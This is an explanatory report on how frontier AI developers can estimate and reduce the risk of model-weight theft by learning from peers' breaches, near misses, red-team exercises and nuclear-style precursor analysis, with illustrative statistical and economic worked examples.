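# Learning from other organizations' breaches, near misses and red-team exercises before AI model weights are stolen

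## Why can an AI developer not wait to learn from its own breach?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. The weights of the most capable models fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a full copy and the computers to run it can use the model, retrain it and pass it on. For that reason, the companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers, or "developers" for short) mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet.

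Organizations tend to get better at keeping secrets by suffering a breach and then spending money on security. That works tolerably well for most of what thieves take, but badly for model weights, because nobody can undo their theft. An AI developer therefore needs another way to learn.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the much lower cost of running a stolen one. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million and took thousands of years of processor time, and Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Developers also need training data and unpublished methods. A thief who has the finished weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of output, and the architecture (the layout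 of the network before training), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

A developer also cannot supervise how thieves use a stolen model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that a legitimate company does.

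Model weights are a digital object with a definite location. A developer can limit access to them to a small number of well-guarded points, but a thief who gets through has a complete copy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats the know-how behind the weights as a separate problem, because it sits in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation.

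### Where the ordinary loop breaks

If an intruder copies customers' payment-card numbers from a retailer's database and sells them, the buyers start using the cards. Banks notice fraudulent purchases on cards that were all used at the same shop, and trace the theft to the retailer. They then cancel the numbers and issue new cards, which makes the stolen list worthless. The retailer fixes the vulnerability and pays whatever it owes. Its board now knows how much weak security costs and approves a bigger budget. The new controls protect future card numbers, which matter as much as the stolen ones did.

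Now run the same steps for weights.

A developer may never discover that its weights were stolen. Copying them leaves the originals in place, and SecurityWeek, in its coverage of RAND's framework, noted that an advanced attacker could get in, take the weights and leave without anyone noticing. Banks can detect card fraud because the thief's purchases pass through them, but a thief can run a stolen model on their own machines without any contact with the developer.

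Even a developer that discovers the theft the same afternoon has no way to disable the stolen weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card number because the number works only through an account the bank controls, but weights can run on a computer with no network connection. The developer can change every password, rebuild its servers and train a better model, and the stolen copy will still run as well as before. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for weights that developers publish on purpose. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who kept a copy still have it. If a thief never posts the weights, the developer cannot even ask a site to remove them.

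Security spending still rises after a theft, and the increase is worthwhile, but it protects only later models. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer could put some improvements in place fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A developer that began that work the day after a theft would probably train several more generations of models before finishing it.

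Stolen models lose their commercial advantage as they age, but they become much less outdated as a source of danger. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones (models whose weights anyone can download). If so, a thief's lead over people using free models might last about that long. But a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so a year later, and a government that spent the year using the model to speed up its own AI research keeps the results. This report therefore uses the term *decisive theft* for the theft of a complete set of frontier weights by someone able to use them, because the developer cannot repair it afterwards.

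### Some terms

Security people use several words for events that fall short of a decisive theft, and for the ways of looking for trouble in advance:

- A *breach* is an event in which someone gets into systems or data without permission. Most breaches at a developer would come nowhere near the weights.
- A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in serious loss but did not. An example would be a misconfigured server that exposed weights for a weekend, where the logs show that nobody came. A *precursor* is an event that completes some of the steps needed for a serious loss, such as the theft of an engineer's password.
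- A *penetration test* is an authorized attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in named systems.
- A *red team* is a group of authorized testers who imitate a particular attacker, and who try the organization's people and its ability to notice them as well as its machines. In AI the phrase often means people who look for prompts that make a model misbehave, which is a different job.
- An *ISAC*, or Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a membership body through which the companies in a sector exchange information about threats.
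- A *warning shot* is a limited harmful event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

### How secure is secure enough?

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. Defenses that stop an amateur may barely delay an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study therefore defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. The study drew on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights.

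| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who try every target at once |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
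| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on the few targets they care about most |

The requirements increase more sharply at the higher levels. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,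 in May 2026.

A developer that rates itself at SL3 or SL4 is in effect predicting how an attack would go, and it needs a basis for that prediction. The easiest basis is that nobody seems to have stolen anything so far.

### The public record, and how little it settles

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two statements appear to differ because a leak by someone with legitimate access may not count as theft. That distinction does not affect whether a developer can recover the weights.

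A year later the finding still seems to hold for frontier developers, since no theft of a complete set of their weights has become public. The closest public case so far is Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, though the partial weights in its customers' accounts are far from a frontier model. Fireworks discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on November 9 that the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A second intrusion, on October 24, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

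There is also plenty of evidence that people want what the weights contain. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by US agencies that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights, so these cases do not count as weight theft. A firm that can distill a model arguably has less reason to steal it, but only to the extent that the copy matches the original model, which the stolen weights would provide.

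The lack of confirmed, publicly documented thefts is not very reassuring, mainly because a theft enters the record only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

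An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose developers notice half of all weight thefts within a year or two, and a third of those they notice become public. One theft in six then enters the record. Someone who began with a 20 percent suspicion that a theft had already happened should come down, on finding the record empty, to about 17 percent. If nine thefts in ten became public, the same empty record would bring the suspicion down to about 2 percent. Nobody knows the true fractions, but for capable states what RAND heard points toward the low end. (The record also covers only a few companies over a few years, which by itself limits how low a yearly rate anyone could infer from it.)

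The Fireworks breach shows that a company's early statement that it has "no evidence" of access does not rule access out. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customer models or datasets. About a month later, after outside investigators had worked on the case, the company reported that the intruder had reached both. The first statement may well have been true when Fireworks made it. Uber, one of the affected customers, says that the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read its data and that Uber's own alerts never fired.

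Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks tied its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's researchers saw this kind of crime run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, which a company will eventually notice. A spy who only wants to copy a set of files is harder to notice because copying them doesn't run up such charges.

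The lack of known thefts is some evidence that thieves who want publicity or a ransom have not stolen a frontier model, since people would know if a criminal group had posted one for download. It is weak evidence about the attackers at the top of RAND's scale, who are best able to use what they steal.

### What could stand in for a first loss

That leaves a developer with four other sources of experience. It can study *peer incidents* (breaches, near misses and control failures at organizations that face similar threats) and change its own practice in response, which academics call *vicarious learning*. It can join an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) or a similar group to hear about attacks that the press never reports. It can pay people to attack it through penetration tests and red-team exercises. And it can treat its own near misses as seriously as actual breaches.

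People in the field seem to want more of this. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what would most improve AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers. The rankings are opinions about what would help, not measurements of what has helped.

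To replace the experience of a breach, a substitute has to come before the developer's model weights are stolen and resemble the developer's own situation closely enough for the lesson to apply. It also has to lead someone to make changes, which a real breach does almost automatically and a report about another company's breach may not.

These requirements conflict. The most instructive event would be the theft of a complete frontier model from a direct competitor, but by then a dangerous model would already be in someone else's hands. Earlier events, such as a stolen password at a supplier or a red team that got halfway, are the easiest to dismiss, because the supplier runs different systems or the red team had help that a real attacker would lack. Sometimes those reasons will be valid. The Fireworks case involved misused credentials and a compromised cloud provider, which are routes that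 could also lead to a frontier developer's weights. But the intruders were criminals seeking access they could resell, so a developer preparing for an attack by a hostile state could reasonably question how much the case applies to it.

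## How much do incidents elsewhere say about one developer's risk?

A developer that has trained frontier models for three years has only that experience from which to judge its risk of theft, and as far as it knows, nothing has gone wrong. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two ways organizations can learn from events that happen to them once or never. An organization can study the few events it has in much more detail, or it can simulate experience by working through near misses and things that might have happened. March and colleagues caution that neither strategy guarantees valid knowledge, and that everyone in an organization can agree on what an event meant and still be wrong.

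A developer can use statistics to make each strategy more exact. It can pool its record with other developers' records, and it can break a theft into steps and count the events that completed some of them. Both methods produce a number, and much of their value is in showing which assumptions that number depends on. The counts of thefts and intrusions at AI developers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

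### What a clean record rules out

Suppose thefts happen at random, at a steady average rate of *r* per lab-year (one developer operating for one year). The chance of seeing none over *T* lab-years is e^(−rT). The usual 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent, or about 3/*T*.

One developer's own record rules out very little. If it has had no thefts in three years, the 95% upper bound on its theft rate is still about 1.0 a year, because a developer that lost its weights once a year on average would have a one-in-twenty chance of going three years without a theft.

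Six developers that have each gone three years without a theft have 18 lab-years between them, which lowers the bound to about 0.17 thefts a year for each developer. That is much lower, but a developer facing 0.17 thefts a year would still have a better than even chance of losing its weights within five years. To bring the bound down to 0.01, all six would need to go 50 years without a theft.

This assumes that every theft would become known. If only half would, 18 lab-years of operation count as nine lab-years of observation, and the bound rises to about 0.33.

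To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, a statistician starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what they believed before seeing the record. A common choice for someone who knows very little is Gamma(0.5, 0), equivalent to starting with half a theft in zero years. The estimate is then 0.5 plus the number of thefts, divided by the number of lab-years. With no thefts in 18 lab-years, it is 0.5/18, or about 0.028 a year. One theft at any of the six developers makes it 1.5/18, or about 0.083, which triples the estimate for everyone in the pool, including those that had no theft.

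The exact factor shouldn't be given much weight, because it depends on the prior. With this prior, the first theft triples the estimate however many lab-years came before it, because 1.5 is three times 0.5. Someone who began with a firmer view, worth two thefts in 20 lab-years, would go from 0.053 to 0.079, an increase of half. Both of the original estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 percent range is from almost nothing to 0.14 around 0.028, and from 0.006 to 0.26 around 0.083. A first theft should raise everyone's estimate by a meaningful amount, but people could still disagree a lot about the resulting figure.

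### Whose records belong in the pool

Pooling the six developers assumes that they all face the same risk, which is reasonable to the extent that the same things could go wrong at each.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts an unusually clear example from aviation. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake in similar conditions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. United's near miss was about as informative for TWA's pilots as one of their own would have been, because both airlines faced the same mountain and the same confusing instructions. Similarly, in nuclear power, a relief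 valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misleading signals temporarily confused the staff, a year and a half before the same kind of confusion contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Frontier developers also share hazards. They rent computers from some of the same cloud companies, run much of the same open-source software and interest the same intelligence services. In 2026, several of them used the same outside evaluator. But they differ in how many employees can reach the weights, how many copies exist and how good their monitoring is. So a developer will usually want to give its peers' experience some weight, but less than its own.

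Statisticians call this partial pooling. A partial-pooling model supposes that each developer has its own rate of theft and that these rates scatter around a common average. If the firms' records differ a lot, the estimate for each firm stays close to that firm's own record. If they differ little, it moves toward the average. With no thefts at any of them, there are no differences to measure, so someone has to choose the discount by judgment. A simple way to do that is to count each lab-year at a peer as a fraction of one's own, and each theft at a peer as the same fraction of a theft. For a developer with three clean lab-years and peers with fifteen, again as an illustration:

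| Weight on peers' experience | 95% upper bound, no thefts | Estimate, no thefts | Estimate after one theft at a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (peers just like us) | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.12 |
| 0 (peers irrelevant) | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A theft at a less similar peer changes the estimate by less. But the estimates also rise as peers' experience gets less weight. A developer that treats other companies' experience as irrelevant has to disregard their clean years as well as their thefts, which leaves only its own three years and a vague prior. A different prior would change the numbers, but the same discount would still have to apply to both clean years and thefts. A security team is using two different weights if it cites the whole industry's clean record in one budget meeting and then, after a competitor's breach, argues that the competitor's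 systems are nothing like its own.

The shared suppliers that make peers relevant also make their records less independent. In the extreme case, where every theft would come through one cloud company and hit all six developers at once, three clean years at six developers amount to three clean years at one cloud company, and the bound on that route goes back up to 1.0 a year. But a theft through the shared supplier would be far more alarming than the table suggests. Every other customer should assume that the intruder may already be in its systems, and should check its logs that day before recalculating anything.

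### Counting the steps before an accident

Pooling six clean records still leaves a developer with no thefts to study. The nuclear industry also has few disasters to study, and its regulator has spent more than four decades learning from less serious events.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979. American nuclear plants must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen these reports and analyze the worrying ones with a computer model of the plant. They set the model to match what happened, leave most other equipment at its normal chance of failing, and calculate how likely reactor core damage was under those conditions. If an event disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance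 of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, the result is the increase in the chance of core damage over the time it was broken.

The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

Most reports from nuclear plants do not reveal an accident precursor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141, analyzed the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection identified a tenth.

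One of the program's most serious cases came from Davis-Besse in 2002. Inspectors working for the plant's owner found cracked, leaking nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. The leak around one nozzle had eaten through the steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. That nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. Later that year the owner found that debris could have clogged the emergency cooling system's sump in an accident, and that the high-pressure pumps would probably have failed if any of that debris had reached them.

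No accident happened, but NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) estimates that the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery was 0.006. The most likely route began with the lining giving way and opening a large hole. The analysts put the chance of that at 0.03 for the year, compared with a normal figure of five in a million. They estimated a 0.2 chance that the sump would then clog, and a 0.8 chance that the clog would stop the cooling. Multiplying the three gives about 0.005, and smaller possible breaks account for the rest.

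None of those inputs came from counting past accidents. A panel of experts estimated how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how long ago the flaw had started, and the NRC acknowledged that the result was no more reliable than those estimates. It reran the model with different assumptions instead of calculating a formal margin of error for the total. The answer ranged from around five in a thousand to nearly one in ten, depending mostly on what the NRC assumed about the sump.

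The reruns also estimated the risk from each fault by itself. It was between a few in a million and a few in 100,000 for the sump problem with a sound reactor vessel, and a few in a million for the pump problem. The plant was dangerous because the faults overlapped. A security team that grades each weakness separately could likewise miss the combined risk of, say, an account that has too much access and a server that nobody monitors.

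### The same method applied to weights

Stealing weights also takes several steps. The thief has to get into the developer's systems, reach a place where they can read the weights, and copy the files out without being stopped. Suppose the six developers pool their internal records and find ten intrusions in 18 lab-years. Investigators conclude that in three of the ten the intruder could have read the weights, but none of the three copied them out.

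Three in ten gives 0.3 for the second step. For the last step, zero out of three doesn't show that removal is impossible, so the analysts follow an old rule of thumb and add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in five, or 0.2. The estimate is 10/18 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.03 thefts per developer per year.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | 95% range | Thefts a year if only this factor changes |
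|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions per lab-year | 0.56 | 10 in 18 lab-years | 0.27 to 1.0 | 0.016 to 0.061 |
| Chance of reaching the weights | 0.3 | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.007 to 0.072 |
| Chance of removing them | 0.2 | 0 of 3, plus the rule of thumb | 0.006 to 0.60 | 0.001 to 0.10 |

The last factor is by far the least certain, and will remain so while few intruders get that far. Red-team exercises can help, though a failed attack is limited evidence of security. If all three factors were at the top of their ranges, the rate would be about 0.4 a year, and at the bottom about one in 10,000. All three are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. But the ranges account only for small samples, and would be wider if they also accounted for investigators being wrong about which intruders could have read the weights.

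Estimating the factors separately gives 0.03, close to the 0.028 from the pooled record of no thefts, but it can reveal a change in risk sooner. At these rates the six developers together would see a theft about once every five years, so if the danger doubled, it could take a decade or more to notice from thefts alone. They would see more than three intrusions a year, and a jump to six or seven would stand out fairly soon. A developer can also act on each factor separately. Because the weight files are so large, a strict limit on outgoing data should lower the chance of removal even if just as many intruders get in.

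Breaking the theft into steps also makes it easier to decide whose experience to use. The Fireworks AI intruders, for example, got in through misused credentials and an outside cloud provider. Their intrusion is decent evidence about how often intruders get in by those routes, even at a much larger developer, but much weaker evidence about what they would find there between the first compromised machine and a set of frontier weights.

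#### What one more near miss adds

The National Academy of Engineering calls precursors inherently ambiguous, because the same event is evidence of both danger (something failed) and safety (the accident didn't happen). The illustrative numbers show how the two balance.

An eleventh intrusion that gets nowhere near the weights wouldn't change the estimate, because it raises the intrusion rate and lowers the fraction of intrusions that reach the weights by the same factor. If the eleventh intruder reaches the weights but leaves without them, the estimate rises only from 0.033 to 0.037, because the calculation also counts the event as a success for the last line of defense. If the intruder takes the weights, the estimate rises to 0.074.

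Whether a near miss counts as a success for the defenses depends on why the intruder left. It does if an outgoing-data alarm cut them off. If they were a criminal looking for computing power to resell and never opened the folder, nothing tested the last defense, and the analysts should leave that factor at 0.2, which makes the estimate 0.044. Only a proper investigation can tell these two cases apart, so the advice from March and colleagues to look harder at single events is useful here.

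NASA's experience shows the danger of counting near misses as successes. Insulating foam broke off and struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. According to the National Academy of Engineering, engineers and managers first treated the strikes as a warning and later as a normal part of flying, until one destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. Even counted as successes, about 65 harmless strikes were weak evidence of safety, because the zero-event bound still allows for a disaster on nearly one in every 20 flights that shed foam.

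#### Averages can hide the event that matters

The ten intrusions in the example needn't be equally dangerous. Suppose criminals carried out nine of them, each with a 1 percent chance of ending in the theft of the weights, and an intelligence service carried out the tenth, with a 50 percent chance. The expected number of thefts is 0.59 in 18 lab-years, which is again about 0.03 a year. But about 85 percent of the risk comes from the tenth intrusion, so a team that spent equal effort on all ten would spend most of its time on the nine that contribute little of the risk.

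The nuclear record fits this pattern. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk. One was a storm in August 2020 that cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from outside power for about 25 hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage from it at eight in 10,000. A simple count of precursors would have given that storm the same weight as a faulty diesel generator.

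### What never enters the record

The bound of 0.33 accounts for thefts that nobody notices, but it depends on developers announcing every theft they do notice, which seems generous. If only a third of the thefts noticed at other companies become public, as in the earlier example, the developer's own three lab-years count as 1.5 and its peers' fifteen count as 2.5. With four effective lab-years in total, the bound is 0.75 a year. Pooling still helps, since the developer's own record would give a bound of 2.0, but peers now contribute only a third as many effective lab-years as before.

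More years of data alone won't establish the true rate of theft, because 0.02 thefts a year that all become known would produce the same number of known thefts as 0.2 a year of which only a tenth become known. A developer also needs an independent measure of how many thefts it doesn't hear about. The problem is worst for the most capable attackers. If only a tenth of thefts by intelligence services became known, 18 lab-years without a known theft would put an upper limit of about 1.7 a year on their rate. That is a higher upper limit than one developer would get from three years without a theft and perfect detection.

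Uneven detection also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose a developer with good monitoring detects three of its four intrusions, while another with poor monitoring detects one of its eight. The second company would look three times safer despite suffering twice as many intrusions, and a peer that chose whose practices to copy based on these records would choose the company with worse security.

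Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, describes the general form of this error. Managers learn from the organizations they can see, which are mostly the survivors. If a risky practice makes firms do either very well or very badly, the firms it harms close or change course. Later observers then find the practice mainly among successful firms and conclude that it works. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, says the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over skeptics, and Denrell realized that someone would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly.

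A developer that lets most of its researchers download the weights may well work faster than its competitors. If nobody hears of a theft there, competitors see a fast company with a clean record and feel pressure to loosen their own rules. In one respect this is worse than Denrell's case, where failed firms drop out of the sample, because a developer whose weights have been secretly copied stays in business and still counts as a success.

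Other companies' incidents are still worth studying. *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, by Park and Puranam, uses computer simulations to show that learning from others can help even when they know nothing extra, because it corrects some of the errors people make when learning only from their own experience. A developer whose loose access rules have never visibly hurt it is probably making one of those errors. But it should learn mainly from detailed accounts of failures, and treat a peer's clean record as weak evidence that the peer's practices are sound.

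Known incidents can also mislead in the other direction. Criminals are easier to notice than spies, so their share of the record is probably too high. After one company announces a breach, others search their own logs and find old intrusions, so the count rises even if attackers are doing nothing new. The other half of the calculation, the number of lab-years, is easier to estimate for AI than for biology, because people know roughly who the frontier developers are. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, the United States lacked both a comprehensive system for tracking accidents in high-containment biological laboratories and a reliable count of those laboratories.

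### Attackers change their methods

The biggest difference between a reactor and a data center is that people are trying to make the data center fail. Corrosion doesn't speed up because the backup pumps are broken, but an intruder who learns that a monitoring system is down can choose that week to copy the files. Multiplying average probabilities therefore tends to understate the risk from a skilled attacker, who looks for the moment when several weaknesses overlap. The National Academy of Engineering suggests a check that also applies to security. If events that combine two failures occur more often than the multiplication predicts, the failures aren't independent and the estimate is too low.

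Old data also become less useful as developers and attackers adapt. When a developer closes the route that an intruder used, the past rate overstates the danger from that route and may understate the danger from the next one attackers try. More valuable weights also attract more effort from attackers. A method that works at one company is likely to turn up at others within weeks, so thefts may come in clusters, contrary to the assumption of a steady rate.

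One rough correction is to discount lab-years by age as well as by similarity. If the latest year counts in full, the year before as half and the year before that as a quarter, the six developers' 18 clean lab-years shrink to 10.5. The upper bound then rises from 0.17 to about 0.29 thefts a year, even if the developers would have noticed and announced every theft.

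## Is it rational to wait for someone else's breach before spending?

To decide when to pay for better security, a developer needs more than an estimate of how likely a theft is. Spending now may buy protection against an attack that never comes, while waiting may let the developer find out which attacks are real before paying to stop them. Economists have worked out when waiting is the better choice. Their arguments hold up well for most of what companies protect, but they depend on the company being able to recover from the losses it learns from.

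### Why companies wait

In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) studied major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase and found that companies increased their security spending immediately and significantly afterward. Target had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security over several years, but after its 2013 breach it sped up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. This pattern is common enough to distort the statistics. Gandal, Moore and colleagues point out in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms that spend more on security often appear to suffer more attacks, because many of them spent the money after a breach.

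Gordon and colleagues argue that some of this delay is rational. They treat security spending as a *real option*, meaning a company can invest but doesn't have to do so now. The option to wait is worth more when the company is less sure what the investment will achieve, and when it can't get its money back.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn illustrated in 2003 how waiting can be rational, using an invented company that can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a nonrefundable $1 million. The consultants will save it either $200,000 or $40,000 a month, with equal odds, and after one month the company will know which. If it hires them at once, its expected net saving is $440,000. If it waits a month and hires them only if the savings turn out to be high, its expected net saving is $600,000. Waiting costs an expected $100,000 in missed savings, but it avoids an expected loss of $260,000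 from hiring consultants who aren't worth their fee.

In their 2015 version, the company joins a group that shares breach reports, which let it predict the savings with 85 percent accuracy. It hires the consultants immediately if it predicts high savings, and otherwise waits the month to check. Its expected saving rises to $646,000, and it now acts early half the time instead of never. If the predictions were less than about 72 percent accurate, the company would do better to ignore them and wait. Gordon and colleagues expect accuracy to be highest among similar firms, and similarity was also the condition for pooling developers' records.

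Shared information can also encourage delay. *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity* (Cai and Zhao, 2023) found that a firm becomes more likely to defer investment when the information points to a low benefit from investing, and less likely when it points to a high one. This is a problem for AI developers because spies may leave no trace. If no member of a sharing group has noticed a theft, every member has a reason to wait, even if thefts have happened.

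### Letting attackers find the weak points

A company may also wait because it doesn't know which defense to buy. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled this as a repeated game called the *iterated weakest link*. A defender faces 25 possible threats and can block each one by paying for a matching defense. The attacker knows exactly what each attack would cost and always uses the cheapest unblocked one, if that attack is profitable. The defender is uncertain about those costs, so it can easily spend money on the wrong defenses. After each successful attack, it learns which threat was the weakest link and can block it before the next round.

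Böhme and Moore compared a defender who has only one chance to invest with a defender who can add more defenses later:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at the start, more chances later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

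At an uncertainty of 1, a defender that can also buy defenses later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending is 53 percent, compared with 31 percent for a defender with only one chance to buy. At higher levels of uncertainty, the defender with only one chance buys nothing.

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks hadn't foreseen how quickly this would happen. They lost money, but they learned where to spend next, and many later gave customers devices that checked PINs for online payments too.

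Such losses are acceptable in the model because a defender who loses a round gives up half of one round's income and keeps the asset. The table is based on an asset worth $1 million that earns 5 percent, or $50,000, in each round, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) reached an even stronger conclusion in favor of reacting. It modeled a company's systems as a network of states, such as "has control of the web server", joined by the steps an intruder can take between them. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the steps, which makes each one more expensive for the attacker. The attacker sees this allocation and then picks a route. After each attack, the defender learns the route used and moves some of the budget there.

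Barth and colleagues proved that over many attacks, this reactive defender does about as well as one who knew the whole system from the beginning and chose the best fixed defense, as measured by the attacker's average profit. The proven limit on the gap in average profit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of attacks, so halving it takes about four times as many. The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move its budget without penalty, and that it can see what past attackers did.

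The reactive defender in the proof starts out knowing nothing about its system, so it spends nothing on any step until someone attacks, and the first attacker meets no defense. A bank can absorb that loss if the first attack is one of thousands, but a developer protecting its weights can't. Barth and colleagues warn against purely reactive defense where an attack would be catastrophic, because the defender gets no "next round" in which to use what it learned.

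Reacting also has less of an advantage when the defender already knows what the attacker wants. In one example from Barth and colleagues, a thief wants only one of many targets that look the same to the defender. A defender planning in advance has to spread its budget evenly, whereas a reactive one soon learns which target matters. They also show that if only one thing in a system is worth stealing, the best defense puts the whole budget on the narrowest set of steps that every route to it must cross. A developer worried about weight theft already knows the target, so it can defend its weights this way before losing anything.

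### When the first loss is final

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $2 million on a control that would completely stop one kind of attack for five years. There is a 50% chance that the threat is real. If so, the threat will cost the developer $1 million a year until the developer buys the control.

Buying the control now costs $2 million whether or not the threat is real. If the developer waits a year, there is a 50 percent chance that it loses $1 million and then buys the control for $2 million. Otherwise it pays nothing, so its expected cost is $1.5 million. If the developer can learn today from another company's experience whether the threat is real, it buys the control only if it needs it, for an expected cost of $1 million. In this version, waiting is sensible, but learning from a peer is better.

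The threat could instead be a single, irreversible theft that costs $100 million, rather than a yearly loss. If the threat is real, the theft has a 10 percent chance of happening in the first year. Buying now still costs $2 million. Waiting a year carries a 5 percent chance of theft, for an expected loss of $5 million. It also carries a 45 percent chance that the threat is real but no theft has happened yet, in which case the developer buys the control, adding $0.9 million to the expected cost.

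| Choice | Threat costs $1m a year | Threat is one $100m theft |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Wait a year, then buy if the threat is real | $1.5m | $5.9m |
| A peer's experience settles the question at once | $1.0m | $1.0m |

The wait-and-see models assume that the loss from waiting is small compared with what the lesson can save. In the consultants example, a month's delay could cost at most $200,000. In the theft example, a perfect answer can save at most $2 million, the price of a control that the developer might not need, while the wait exposes it to a loss of $100 million. Even if the developer were sure of getting a perfect answer, it should wait only if the answer would arrive within about ten weeks.

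The figure of $5.9 million also understates the cost of waiting, because it assumes that the developer knows by the end of the year whether the threat is real. It would know if the threat were a yearly loss of $1 million, but a rare theft usually doesn't happen in a given year even when the threat is real. A developer that began the year thinking the threat was 50 percent likely to be real, and saw no theft, should still think there is a 47 percent chance that it is, or higher if it might have missed a theft. If it then buys the control anyway, the expected cost of having waited is $6.9 million.

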